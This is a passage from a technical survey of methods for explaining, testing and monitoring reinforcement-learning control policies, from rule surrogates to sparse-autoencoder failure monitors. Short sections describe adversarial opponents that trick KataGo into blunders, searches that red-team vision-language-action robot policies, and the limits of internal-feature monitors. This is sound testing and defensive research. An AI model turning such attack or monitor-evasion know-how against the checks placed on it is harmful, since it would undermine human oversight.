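### Slanted tests and linear formulas

Ordinary trees test one variable at a time, so they can only approximate the braking policy's diagonal boundary, v − g = 1, with a staircase of small steps. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) instead uses oblique tests, which compare a weighted sum of variables with a threshold. Each leaf contains a linear formula for the action rather than a fixed value. A tree with two oblique tests, "v − g is at most 0" and "v − g is at most 4", reproduces the braking policy exactly.

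ORCAID, published in July 2026, builds its rules as follows:

1. It runs the policy, groups the visited states into clusters, and draws new states at random around the cluster centres. This keeps the most common states from dominating the fit. The policy supplies the action for each new state.
2. It looks for the oblique test that lets a separate linear formula fit best on each side. It tries many random candidates and refines the best one if the error is still too large, then repeats the search on each side.
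3. It drops variables that barely matter and merges neighbouring regions if one formula fits both nearly as well.
4. It lets the rules control the system, as in DAgger, and refits them with data from states where they differed strongly from the policy.

In Mountain Car, a model with only two rules performed as well as the network. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues compared ORCAID with ordinary trees and two established rule learners, Cubist and RuleFit, on nine control tasks. They measured a model's size by counting its conditions and the numbers in its tests and formulas. ORCAID's models were smaller than Cubist's on every task, but Cubist had a lower test error on seven of the nine and tied on another. The paper's claim that ORCAID represents policies more accurately than its competitors therefore doesn't hold for Cubist.

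The results for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, show how little fidelity can reveal about performance:

| Surrogate | Reward, as a share of the network's | Test error (mean squared, × 1,000) | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORCAID | 89% | 51 | 720 |
| Cubist | 86% | 46 | 850 |
| RuleFit | 85% | 77 | 287 |
| Ordinary tree | 17% | 56 | 4,238 |

RuleFit had the largest error in imitating the network but kept most of the network's reward, while the ordinary tree had a smaller error and lost nearly all of the reward. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues attribute such mismatches to small differences that add up over a run. The models' sizes range from 19 for a simple pole-balancing task to 3,215 for a running robot with 17 state variables. Nobody can take in 3,215 numbers, so a model that large is "interpretable" only in a limited sense.

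A rough surrogate can still be useful for generating hypotheses to test on the network. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues mirrored ORCAID's rules, for example by reversing the sign of a joint angle in the conditions, and let the mirrored rule override the network wherever it applied. If this raised the reward, the network had failed to learn a symmetry of the task. This is direct evidence about the network because the network was running during the test. For Hopper, surrogates with just two regions led to a significant improvement in 67% of cases, by up to 5.8%.

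### Language models as judges of an explanation

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues asked six language models to act as control experts and compare the surrogates, and did no human study. The judges weren't shown how well each surrogate performed. They scored the surrogates from 1 to 5 on 15 questions and then named a winner. For the pendulum, ORCAID averaged 4.0 and the ordinary tree 1.7. ORCAID won every verdict against ordinary trees on seven tasks, but only half of them on Hopper and the running robot, where its own surrogates were large.

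Several questions were directly about the number of regions or parameters, so the scores partly repeat the size measurements. ORCAID was also always "Model A", so any preference for the first model shown would have helped it. Other questions, such as whether an explanation stays the same under small disturbances, could not be answered by reading.

One judge called the pendulum tree "unverifiable, brittle, and ultimately untrustworthy", although a solver had checked VIPER's tree for toy Pong in seconds. The scores suggest that language models find short, clearly structured sets of rules easier to understand. We don't know whether people would agree. The judges also had no access to the networks, so they could not assess whether the rules described the networks accurately.

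### Rules in the vocabulary of the task

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, July 2026) describes policies with logical rules instead of formulas. As in Hayes and Shah's system, people first choose the predicates. In a simulated warehouse, these cover what a robot is carrying and the direction and distance of shelves, goals and other robots. Each recorded state becomes an example in which the robot's actual action should follow from the rules and the other actions should not. A program called ILASP searches for the shortest set of rules that fits the examples.

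Under one resulting rule, a robot moves forward if it is carrying nothing and a shelf ready for delivery is at most one cell to the north. Even short rules are easy to misread. The paper describes a loading rule as applying one cell below a shelf, but the printed rule requires a distance of 0.

To measure fidelity, Veronese and colleagues use an "activation rate". For each action it is

(times the robot took the action and the rules allowed it) / (times the robot took the action)

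This measure doesn't count cases where the rules call for an action that the robot did not take, so a set of rules that allowed every action in every state would score 100%. Even so, the overall rate for the warehouse peaked at almost 30%, which means the rules don't cover most of what the robots do.

The rate varied by action. The rate for loading a shelf rose during training, while the rates for movements stayed nearly constant, perhaps because a robot can reach the same position in several ways (three left turns equal one right turn). When Veronese and colleagues tested the rules in larger warehouses, the rates fell, but the rate for loading remained fairly high. An engineer could therefore rely more on the loading rules than on the others, a difference that a single figure for the whole policy would not show.

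### Converting the network exactly

All these surrogates learn from sampled states. Logemann and Veith point out in *Analyzing Exact Output Regions of Reinforcement Learning Policy Neural Networks* that a tree learned this way covers only what the agent has done so far. Their algorithm instead converts the network itself into a tree that gives the same output for every input.

Each test in the tree checks whether one ReLU unit is on. For the braking policy, the tree first tests whether v − g is above 0, and then whether v − g − 4 is above 0. Each path sets which units are on and off, so each leaf contains the linear formula for that pattern. The algorithm adds a branch only if a linear program finds that some permitted input could reach it. The tree for this policy therefore has three leaves, one for each of the policy's linear pieces.

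Anything proved about this tree is true of the network, but the tree may be enormous. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) shows that its size grows only polynomially with the width of the hidden layers if the numbers of layers, inputs and outputs are fixed. Its size also depends heavily on the number of inputs. A single layer of 48 ReLU units can divide the state space into at most 1,177 regions with 2 inputs, but about 270 trillion with Aurora's 30.

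Sometimes the exact tree is tiny. Logemann and Veith converted a network that adjusts a solar power system's output to keep voltages steady in a simulated grid. The tree had two regions, and nearly all the simulated data fell into one of them. In practice, the network was a pair of linear formulas that an engineer could read directly.

### Simple controllers with bad runs

A surrogate that earns as much reward as the network may still fail in ways the network does not. In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023) looked for "persistent solutions", runs in which the system never gets close to its target state. They searched for starting states that led to especially poor runs, then used interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors, to prove that the runs exist.

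One task was to swing a pendulum up and balance it. The researchers trained a deep network, then fitted a small network and short formulas to its data. Fitting alone gave an average return of −1,061, compared with −149 for the deep network, so they tuned the fitted controllers for higher reward. This improved performance, but the controllers were no longer being adjusted to imitate the deep network.

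The table includes a formula from earlier work by other researchers. The two simulators differ only in whether they compute each new position from the old velocity or the updated one. Returns closer to zero are better. The averages are for runs of 200 steps, and the worst runs lasted 1,000.

| Controller | Average return, training simulator | Average return, other simulator | Worst run found, other simulator |
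|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network | −149 | −138 | −401 |
| Small network (10 units) | −157 | −304 | −747 |
| Published formula | −150 | −703 | −5,391 |

In the training simulator, the formula performed as well as the deep network on average. In the other simulator, it has a periodic orbit, a motion that repeats forever without the pendulum settling upright. One of the formulas Cyranka and colleagues fitted has such an orbit even in the training simulator. They found no stable periodic orbits for the deep network on this task, although some of its runs were far worse than average.

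The worst result for a fitted formula in the training simulator was −9,869.6, or −π² for each of 1,000 steps, which is the score of a pendulum that hangs straight down and never moves. Both fitted formulas output zero torque in exactly that position, but a slight push would set the pendulum swinging. The periodic orbits are a more serious problem than this one. Cyranka and colleagues report that they are stable, so nearby runs stay near them.

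On a second task, where a cart has to swing up a pole, the formula again lost more of its average return than the deep network when the simulator changed, though the small network had the worst single run. Cyranka and colleagues conclude that simpler controllers have more persistent bad solutions. Their averages support this, but two tasks are not enough to establish a general rule.

### When does a proof about the surrogate apply to the network?

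A surrogate can be safe where the network is not, and the periodic orbits suggest that it can also have faults that the network lacks. A proof about one therefore carries over to the other only if there is a limit on how much they differ. Let S be the surrogate and N the network, and suppose that

for every state x in the region, |S(x) − N(x)| ≤ δ

If the simpler model S differs from the network N by at most δ everywhere in this region, and S always brakes at a level of at least 1 + δ there, then N always brakes at a level of at least 1. We cannot get δ from average fidelity, because the average error can be tiny even when the error in one state is large.

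A verifier could establish δ by proving that no state gives a larger difference. But a verifier that can do this for the network can often check the original property directly. Using the surrogate makes sense if one value of δ supports many later proofs, or if it makes an otherwise impractical proof about whole runs possible. Such a proof must show that the surrogate stays safe even if its action is off by up to δ at every step. If no verifier can handle the network, an engineer can run the surrogate in its place, as Bastani and colleagues intended, so that the proof applies to the controller in use.

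## In what situations does a given behaviour appear?

Cyranka and colleagues searched for the starting states that led to a controller's worst runs. A similar search can find the situations in which a policy moves jerkily or passes close to obstacles. Whether an action is jerky depends on what came before it. Braking at level 4 is smooth if the level was already 4 a moment earlier, and abrupt if it was 0. To search for such behaviour, an engineer first has to assign a number to each whole run.

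### Scoring runs and sampling situations

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2020), in *RoCUS*, mostly use averages along the robot's path:

b = (1/‖τ‖) ∫ V(x) ds

Here τ is the run, ‖τ‖ is the length of its path, and V(x) is a quantity measured at each point x. If V is the distance to the nearest obstacle, b is the average clearance. If V is the size of the jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), b measures how jerky the run was. Another score measures legibility (how easily an onlooker could guess the robot's goal from its motion).

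One way to find these situations is to run the policy in many of them and keep those where the behaviour scores highest. This misses the behaviour if there are too few runs, and returns near-copies of the most extreme case if there are too many. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that swerves worst when it meets a farm animal at 60 miles per hour. If the car will only drive in New York City, its makers would learn more from the milder swerve it makes when a pedestrian steps out.

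Their method therefore weighs how strongly a situation produces the behaviour against how common the situation is. It samples tasks t, such as layouts of obstacles, and runs τ from the posterior distribution

p(t, τ | b̂ = b\*) ∝ p(b̂ = b\* | t, τ) × p(τ | t) × p(t)

The first factor is a bell curve that is highest when the run's score b equals the target b\*. It uses b̂, which is b with random noise added, because without the noise only exact matches would count and the sampler would hardly ever find one. The user sets the curve's width through α, roughly the share of ordinary runs that count as a match. To find the highest scores instead of a particular value, the method rescales b to lie between 0 and 1 and sets the target to 1. The second factor is how likely the run is in the given task, and the third, the prior, is how likely that task is where the robot will work.

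Suppose pedestrians step out on 10% of trips and the first factor gives them a weight of 0.5, while farm animals appear on 0.1% of trips and get the full weight of 1. The products are 0.05 and 0.001, so pedestrians appear 50 times as often as farm animals among the samples. A search for the worst case would return only the farm animals.

A program draws the samples by changing the current task slightly, running the controller and comparing the new task's posterior with the old one's. It always accepts a more probable task and sometimes accepts a less probable one, so in the long run each task appears in proportion to its posterior. Each analysis used 10,000 samples, discarded the first half and took one to three hours.

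The width of the curve depends on the policy's own range of scores, so the method will return "jerky" samples even for a policy that is never very jerky. An engineer should therefore look at the scores as well as the patterns.

### What the samples revealed about three kinds of controller

In the first experiment, a point-sized robot crossed an arena with random obstacles, from the lower left corner to the upper right. One controller was a neural network trained to imitate example paths. The second was a planner that grows a tree of random points until it connects the start to the goal. The third, called a dynamical system, was a formula that steers the robot straight toward the goal and bends its path around obstacles. For each controller, Zhou and colleagues sampled layouts in which the robot strayed least from the straight line between start and goal.

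| Controller | Average deviation, ordinary layouts | Average deviation, sampled layouts | Pattern in the samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.378 | 0.301 | Paths mostly on the left, close to obstacles |
| Random-tree planner | 0.470 | 0.162 | Open diagonal corridor with obstacles on both sides |
| Dynamical system | 0.256 | 0.084 | Similar corridor, with some obstacles at its two ends |

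Nothing in the network's design favours the left, and the bias persisted when the researchers restarted the sampler, so they attribute it to the training data or to chance during training. They think the network passes close to obstacles because a smoothing step had pulled the example paths tight around corners. Both explanations are plausible, and retraining the network on different paths would test them. The network still strayed about 80% as far as usual in the sampled layouts, so even its straightest runs were not straight.

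In the second experiment, a robot arm with seven joints reaches for targets on either side of a divider under a table. The dynamical system succeeded in less than 15% of attempts. When the researchers sampled targets where the hand ended up closest to its goal, all of them were on the left. On the right, the forearm or elbow tended to catch on the divider even though the hand avoided it. After the researchers increased the margin around the divider's edges from 10 to 20 centimetres, the samples covered both sides.

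A network trained by reinforcement learning had no such preference for one side. Zhou and colleagues also checked 2,000 targets for any that made its motion hard to read and found none. If those targets were independent random draws, a policy whose motion is hard to read for 0.15% of targets would still pass this test one time in 20.

### Behaviour as a number computed from the policy

Once an engineer knows where a behaviour appears, they may want to know why the policy has it. *BXRL*, published in March 2026, argues that existing methods explain an action, a run or a whole policy, but don't let the user pick out one recurring pattern. For example, a music service might play the same song for 10% of requests, where each choice may be reasonable and only the pattern needs explaining.

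The paper defines a behaviour measure as any function m that assigns a number to each policy, with larger numbers for stronger behaviour. Its examples are averages over a fixed list of observations. For jerkiness, the measure is

m(π) = E[‖μ(o′) − μ(o)‖²]

where o and o′ are consecutive observations from the list and μ is the policy's average action. If the braking car starts at v = 10 and g = 8, its first four brake levels are 2, 2, 1.5 and 1.125. Its jerkiness over these three pairs is (0 + 0.25 + 0.14)/3, or 0.13.

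A behaviour in this sense is a tendency to choose certain actions in certain situations, and a policy can have it to any degree. It doesn't include the consequences of those actions, so a measure of dangerous driving would include the probability of speeding up behind a slow car, but not whether a crash follows. Computing such a measure requires no simulation, and the result doesn't vary by chance. (The formal definition is broader and also covers a policy's crash rate in a given environment, because that number depends on the policy too.)

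The measure m also has a derivative with respect to the network's weights, which is useful for investigating why the behaviour occurs. *BXRL* proposes comparing the direction that increases m with the direction each training record moved the weights, to find the experiences that strengthened the behaviour. Shapley values could divide m among the inputs, and COUNTERPOL, described earlier, could look for the smallest change to the policy that lowers m. The paper implements none of these three methods.

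The demonstration uses a measure for collisions on a simulated highway. The researchers hand-picked six scenes in which a car changed lanes or sped up and crashed two time steps later. The measure is the average probability that the policy gives to the actions that led to these crashes, and they plotted it over the course of training. The policy first learned to avoid crashes by slowing down and keeping right. Later it sped up and crashed more often, because the reward for speed outweighed the penalty for crashing. That explanation came from the separate parts of the reward rather than from the measure, so the example doesn't yet show that a behaviour measure helps explain anything.

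The choice of observations can also distort the result. If a measure of overtaking checks for a lane change 20 metres behind the next car, a policy that changes lanes at 10 metres may score low even though it overtakes just as often. The chosen observations may also include some that a policy never encounters, where its actions can be arbitrary.

### Showing people a policy in unfamiliar situations

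Recorded runs usually come from the conditions in which the policy was trained, so they can mislead people about how it will act elsewhere. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) interrupt a run at a random point and let a second policy steer the agent somewhere new. They then return control to the original policy and show people what it does from there. This method aims to reveal how the policy behaves in places it seldom visits, unlike the methods that change actions in one recorded run.

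The agent gets to each new state by taking real actions, so the state must be reachable. The videos should help when the agent will start from a different but reachable place. They are unlikely to help if the rules of motion change everywhere.

An online experiment tested this with Mechanical Turk workers, using an agent in a small grid of four connected rooms. The second policy was hand-written to reach all parts of the grid evenly. Each participant watched ten videos of one type and answered ten questions. The "random" videos showed ordinary runs, and the "critical" videos showed runs containing the states where the policy was most certain of its action.

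In the first task, participants saw the agent in a room where it had not started during training and chose which of three continuations was the agent's. In the second task, they predicted whether the agent would reach its goal.

| Videos | Correct continuation (participants) | Correct prediction of success (participants) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4% (10) | 63% (19) |
| Critical | 15% (10) | 64% (17) |
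| Counterfactual | 36% (10) | 69% (21) |

The advantage in the first task was statistically significant, but guessing would score 33%. The agent usually succeeded when it started in its training room and failed when it started in the new one, and one of the wrong answers showed a policy that always succeeded. Seeing only successes probably misled people into choosing that answer. The new videos seem to have corrected that impression without helping people recognize the agent.

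The differences in the second task were not significant. Each of the two policies tested there could succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions covered the rooms evenly, someone who answered "fail" every time would have scored about 75%, more than any group did. Frost and colleagues suggest that developers with more time and experience might benefit more.

### Searching for failures

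If an engineer already knows what must not happen, a program can search for it directly. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, define falsification as finding

x such that f(x) ∉ ψ

where x is a sequence of disturbances, such as gusts of wind or the moves of other cars, f(x) is the run that results, and ψ is the set of runs that satisfy the property. A related task is to find the failure with the highest probability p(x).

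Most searches need a score that measures how close a run came to failing. For the property "the gap is always positive", the score can be the smallest gap in the run. If the braking car starts at v = 10 and g = 5, its smallest gap over three steps is 1.97. If it starts at g = 3 instead, the smallest gap is 0.75. Neither run fails, but the lower score at g = 3 leads the search to try smaller starting gaps, and it finds a crash at g = 1. The search needs only a simulator, so it works for policies far too large for a verifier.

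When the only result is "failed" or "did not fail", a search has no such slope to follow. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) faced this problem in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* with a simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would need over 300,000 episodes, more than the training had used, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall. They instead trained a network on records of earlier, weaker versions of the policy to predict failures, then tested the final policy from the starting positions the network rated most dangerous. This typically found a fall within 33 episodes. The method works only if the weaker versions fail in similar ways to the final one.

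Another option is to train an opponent. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) did this against KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human. The opponents they trained won more than 97% of games by luring KataGo into serious blunders, without playing Go well themselves.

*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) points out that falsification tends to settle on one failure, such as the most likely or most severe. In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) also reward variety when testing large robot policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Their search varied 25 scene parameters, including object positions, lighting and camera angle, and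 favoured scenes that produced new patterns of activity inside the network. A search for failures alone kept returning to a few similar scenes. The table gives success rates, and its last column is for policies retrained on their own successful runs in the scenes found.

| Policy | Standard tasks | Scenes found by the search | Same scenes after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 96.8% | 54.8% | 56.1% |
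| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.2% | 47.2% | 69.1% |
| π0.5 | 98.4% | 38.0% | 81.8% |

The search kept only scenes where the policy had both failed and succeeded at least once in four attempts, so the scenes were difficult but possible. The middle column therefore doesn't estimate how often the robots would fail in ordinary use. Retraining lowered success on the standard tasks by 2 to 7 percentage points.

### What sampling cannot rule out

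A search that finds no failures doesn't prove that the policy never fails. Random testing can put an upper bound on the failure rate, but Uesato and colleagues show that being confident the rate is below ε takes at least 1/ε episodes. For a car that may crash at most once in 100 million miles, that means at least 100 million miles of test driving. A directed search finds failures sooner, but a search that finds none is harder to interpret, because it may have missed the situations where the policy fails. Zhou and colleagues' sampler never tries tasks that have zero probability under the prior, and its small steps may never reach an isolated group of tasks where the behaviour occurs.

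Policies with clean test records can also differ widely in reliability. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy, 36 never failed during random testing. Using their directed method, they picked out a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would have selected.

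## What happens inside the network when it picks an action?

Policies that behave alike in every test may still compute their actions differently, so some researchers study a network's activations, the values it computes as it turns an input into an action. Activations depend on the input, even though the network's weights stay fixed after training.

Recording a network's activations shows which ones accompany a behaviour, but not which ones produce it. In the braking policy, b = ReLU(v − g) − ReLU(v − g − 4), the second unit keeps the brake level from rising above 4. Because it is active only when the car brakes at that maximum, someone who recorded its activity would probably conclude that it makes the car brake hard. We can test its effect by setting its output to zero and letting the network finish its calculation. At g = 1 and v = 9, this raises the brake level from 4 to 8.

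Changing an input can't isolate a cause in this way, because it affects both units at once. However, an internal edit can create a combination of activations that no input produces, such as the second unit being on while the first is off. Forcing this combination gives a negative brake level, and we learn little from that about how the policy normally works.

### A maze-solver with a movable goal

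*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes an early study of this kind, which edited a maze-solving network with 3.5 million weights. The network takes an image of the maze as input. During training, the goal was a piece of cheese that was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right anyway. Predictions of whether the agent would reach the cheese, based on three distances such as the number of steps from the fork in the route to the cheese, were right in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would.

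About halfway through this network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called channels. Each channel works like a rough map of the maze. Mini and colleagues picked out by eye 11 channels that had high values where the cheese was, then replaced their values with those from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's most likely action at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with only 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

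The channels therefore influence the agent mainly through the location of the cheese, but a second test supported this less strongly. Averaged over all the squares of 30 mazes, swapping the channels changed the action probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese location was random and by 0.88% when it was the same. If the channels carried only the cheese's location, the 0.88% should be close to zero. Swapping 11 other channels, chosen at random, changed the probabilities by about 0.6% or less.

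Mini and colleagues also set a single activation in one channel to 5.5, at the point that corresponds to a chosen square, and left the other 32,767 alone. The agent often walked to the chosen area and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they used the geometric mean of the probabilities of the steps that lead straight to the target:

P = (π₁ × π₂ × … × πₜ)^(1/t)

On 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, P averaged 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11 edited. With a probability of 0.695 at each step, the agent would follow a ten-step route exactly about 3% of the time.

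The edit worked worst in large mazes and for targets far from the usual route to the top right. Moving the real cheese attracted the agent more reliably than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it. Mini and colleagues also computed the difference between the activations with and without cheese. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. The edits therefore show that these activations influence the agent's route, but they don't fully explain how it chooses one.

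In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and found 59 channels that store planned moves. A high value at a square in a "right" channel, for instance, means that a box on that square will go right. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, because erasing a random 37 of the 59 still cut the rate by 41.3%.

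Editing these and related channels could also change the agent's move. The success rate ranged from 53.2% for channels that store the agent's own path to 99.7% for those that hold its next action. Taufeeque and colleagues could not find a clear role for 21 of the 96 channels.

### Matching neurons to the branches of a tree

In a small network, researchers can examine every neuron in a layer. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, looked for the situations each neuron responds to:

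1. They ran the policy and recorded the state and each neuron's output at every step.
2. For each neuron, they fitted a small decision tree that predicts its output from the state. This is a surrogate for one neuron instead of the whole policy.
3. They read each path through the tree as a description of a situation, such as "the back shin is turning quickly and the body is falling".
4. They trained a second model to work backwards from the neuron's output to the path, because a robot in use may not have access to the full state.

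One task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot runs in a straight line. One neuron's output rose and fell with the phases of the stride. Another had two branches that matched forms of tripping, one where a foot touched down too early and one where the robot began to flip forwards. One step after the early-touchdown branch, the reward for forward movement averaged 5.4, compared with 6.2 at other times. After the flip branch, it was higher at first (7.1 against 5.4) but lower by the fourth step (5.0 against 6.7), as we'd expect from a robot that throws itself forwards and lands badly.

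These results are correlations, and inferring the situation from a neuron's output was unreliable. In the network design that scored best overall, only 47% to 60% of the conditions inferred this way were true of the actual state, depending on the task.

In the driving task, where the policy steered a simulated car along a lane using camera images, Wang and colleagues tested the causal role of eight neurons by removing them one at a time. One neuron responded in most detail when the car was to the right of the lane's centre. Two others mostly followed the car's speed, and a fourth had no tree because its output didn't depend clearly on the state. The researchers suspected that these last three mattered little for staying in the lane. With any one of the three removed, the car still completed 97% to 100% of its route. Removing any of the other five reduced this to between 3% and 29%.

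The trees therefore helped to predict which neurons the policy could do without. The test didn't check what the important neurons do. If the car crashes without a certain neuron, the policy needs that neuron, but the tree fitted to the neuron may still be wrong about what it does.

### Phases of a running stride

A person's stride has phases, such as the time when a foot is on the ground. Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, published in March, looked for similar phases in a HalfCheetah policy with two hidden layers of 256 units. They recorded 5,000 states from five runs, placed them on a two-dimensional map with similar states close together, and grouped them into between 2 and 20 clusters. They chose the number of clusters that made the next cluster easiest to predict, which means the lowest value of

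H = −Σᵢ p(i) Σⱼ p(j | i) log p(j | i)

where p(i) is the share of states in cluster i and p(j | i) is the probability that cluster j comes next. The result was ten clusters. A single cluster containing everything would have scored a perfect zero, so a low value doesn't prove that the clusters mean anything. Yasui and colleagues therefore also looked at pictures of the robot in each one.

The pictures show a recognisable stride. The robot is in the air in phase 0, lands on its front leg in phase 1, draws in its rear leg, leans back and takes off again in phase 5. Nine of the ten phases have one usual successor, which follows more than 70% of the time. The exception is phase 5, after which the robot returns to phase 0 in 51% of cases and goes to phase 6 in 45%, where it begins an extra landing and jump. The robot stays in the same phase from one time step to the next only about 5% of the time,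 so each phase is closer to a single frame of the stride than to a longer part of it.

To describe what the policy does in each phase, the researchers fitted a readable model to each joint's torque:

a = f₁(s₁) + f₂(s₂) + … + b

Each f depends on one state variable, so a person can plot it and see how that variable affects the torque. The models accounted for 61% of the variation in the policy's actions in phase 1, when the front leg hits the ground, and for 90% in phase 5. Yasui and colleagues then fitted separate models to the two ways out of phase 5. The speed at which the body tilts mattered much more in the states that led to phase 6, so the researchers concluded that the policy switches between the two patterns according to this speed.

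The evidence for that conclusion is correlational. The study describes the phases as something the policy has learned internally, but it grouped the robot's states and never examined the network's activations. The cycle could come as much from the mechanics of the robot's body as from the network. A simple test would be to change the tilt speed during phase 5 in the simulator and see which phase follows.

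### Sparse features in large robot policies

Large vision-and-language robot policies such as π0.5 have billions of weights, and their individual activations rarely have a clear meaning. One reason is superposition, which means that a layer represents more facts than it has numbers. Suppose a layer has two numbers and represents three facts as directions:

- "gripper near bowl" is (1, 0)
- "bowl grasped" is (−0.5, 0.87)
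- "bowl lifted" is (−0.5, −0.87)

A first number of −1 could mean that the bowl is grasped or that it is lifted, but the full activation (−1, 1.74) is exactly "bowl grasped" at strength 2.

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that looks for such directions. It turns an activation x into a long list of strengths αᵢ, most of them zero, and rebuilds x by adding up the directions in proportion to their strengths. Training minimizes

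‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ αᵢ

where x̂ is the rebuilt activation. The first term penalizes errors, and the second penalizes using many or strong features. In the example, strengths of 1, 3 and 1 would also rebuild (−1, 1.74) exactly, because the three directions add up to zero. Their sum is 5, though, so the penalty favours the simpler answer of 0, 2 and 0. The training needs no labels, and somebody still has to find out what each feature means.

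In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (November 2026) used this technique to monitor the policies OpenVLA, π0.5 and LingBot-VLA 2.0. For OpenVLA, they turned the 4,096 numbers at each position in one layer into 16,384 features, of which 40 to 50 are typically on at once. They fixed a list of concepts in advance, including states such as "bowl grasped" and decisions such as "gripper closes next". They named a feature after a concept if the concept was true at least 90% of the time when the feature fired and the feature fired in at least 5% of the cases where the concept was true. Both conditions had to hold again on new runs.

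On OpenVLA, many features passed this test, but no individual neuron or random direction did. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, an earlier paper by Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, found that training on small datasets makes policies memorize particular episodes. Ahmed and colleagues report that the earlier paper classed at most one feature in ten as general. They attribute the difference to its method, in which the autoencoder averaged over all the positions in a frame and people named the features by inspection.

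### From features to a warning

The monitor, called MIND, tracks whether each named feature is on, how often it has been on over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it has switched. A linear formula combines these numbers into a failure score, and three frames in a row above a threshold set off an alarm. Because the formula is linear, the score splits exactly into one part for each number:

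s − s̄ = Σ wⱼ (zⱼ − z̄ⱼ)

Here zⱼ is the current value, z̄ⱼ is its average in successful runs and wⱼ is its weight. Suppose "bowl grasped" has a weight of −2 and is on in an average of 60% of recent frames in successful runs, but is now on in 0%. It then adds 1.2 to the score. A language model writes a short note that gives the concepts that add the most as the reasons for the alarm.

The table compares MIND with a monitor that takes the full activations as unnamed inputs. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is chance. The figures in brackets are the share of successful runs that had a false alarm.

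| Policy | Tasks | Named features | Full activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Spatial | 1.00 (3%) | 1.00 (2%) |
| OpenVLA | Object | 0.89 (5%) | 0.91 (7%) |
| OpenVLA | Goal | 0.92 (5%) | 0.92 (7%) |
| LingBot-VLA 2.0 | Lift a pot | 0.58 (4%) | 0.60 (4%) |
| LingBot-VLA 2.0 | Press a bell | 0.72 (2%) | 0.63 (3%) |
| π0.5, simulated | Four tasks | 0.991 (3%) | 0.988 (6%) |
| π0.5, real robot | Pot and lid on a stove | 0.70 (13%) | 0.74 (13%) |
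| π0.5, real robot | Stack cups | 0.60 (0%) | 0.61 (13%) |

The readable monitor does about as well as the unreadable one, since most of the differences between them are well within the margin of error. On the simulated π0.5 tasks, it caught 99% of failures, while the unreadable monitor caught 95%. Its typical alarm came 10 steps after the run had started to go wrong, compared with 25 for the unreadable monitor, so it detects failures early but doesn't usually predict them.

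For LingBot-VLA, the monitors received only the opening frames, and most of the pot failures happened later. On the real robot, neither monitor was reliably better than chance. An operator stopped each failing attempt after about two seconds, which left little of the failure to detect. Ahmed and colleagues also report scores of 0.84 and 0.70 on the two real tasks, but these come from the best of several variants, and picking the best result favours variants that scored well by luck.

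The explanations are less accurate than the alarms. The note named the right type of failure in 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, and a mechanical rule applied to the same record was right in 16. On the stove task, the note was right in 3 of the 8 cases the researchers could score. They attribute this to the list of concepts, which doesn't separate all the types of failure.

A note can be wrong when it reports that the policy did not represent the bowl as grasped because no "bowl grasped" feature came on. A feature can be given that name even if it stays off in up to 95% of the frames where the bowl is grasped, so the policy may have represented the grasp in some other way.

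### Do the features cause the movements?

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether OpenVLA acts through the named features by holding one feature at 1.5 times its highest recorded value while the simulated robot moved. For 12 of 14 movements, the share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. Holding other features or random directions at similar strength raised that share by no more than 8 percentage points. In one set of tasks, the "move up" feature raised the share of upward steps from 14% to 100%, and the arm ended 22 centimetres from where it would otherwise have been.

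On π0.5, the same test gave the opposite result. Keeping the activation high for a feature that predicts movement in one direction reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. Like the second unit of the braking policy, the feature is active during a behaviour that it works against. Directions that the researchers fitted using labels had the same problem, so the researchers attribute it to how π0.5 represents its decisions, not to the autoencoder.

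These tests cover only decisions about movement. The names of states, such as "bowl grasped", are still based on correlations, and so are the reasons given for an alarm, which are the concepts that raised the failure score. To show that closing the gripper too early caused a failure, someone would have to suppress that decision and see whether the robot then succeeded.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* also reports internal directions that control how fast and which way a robot moves, for both OpenVLA and another policy, π0, in simulation and on a real arm.

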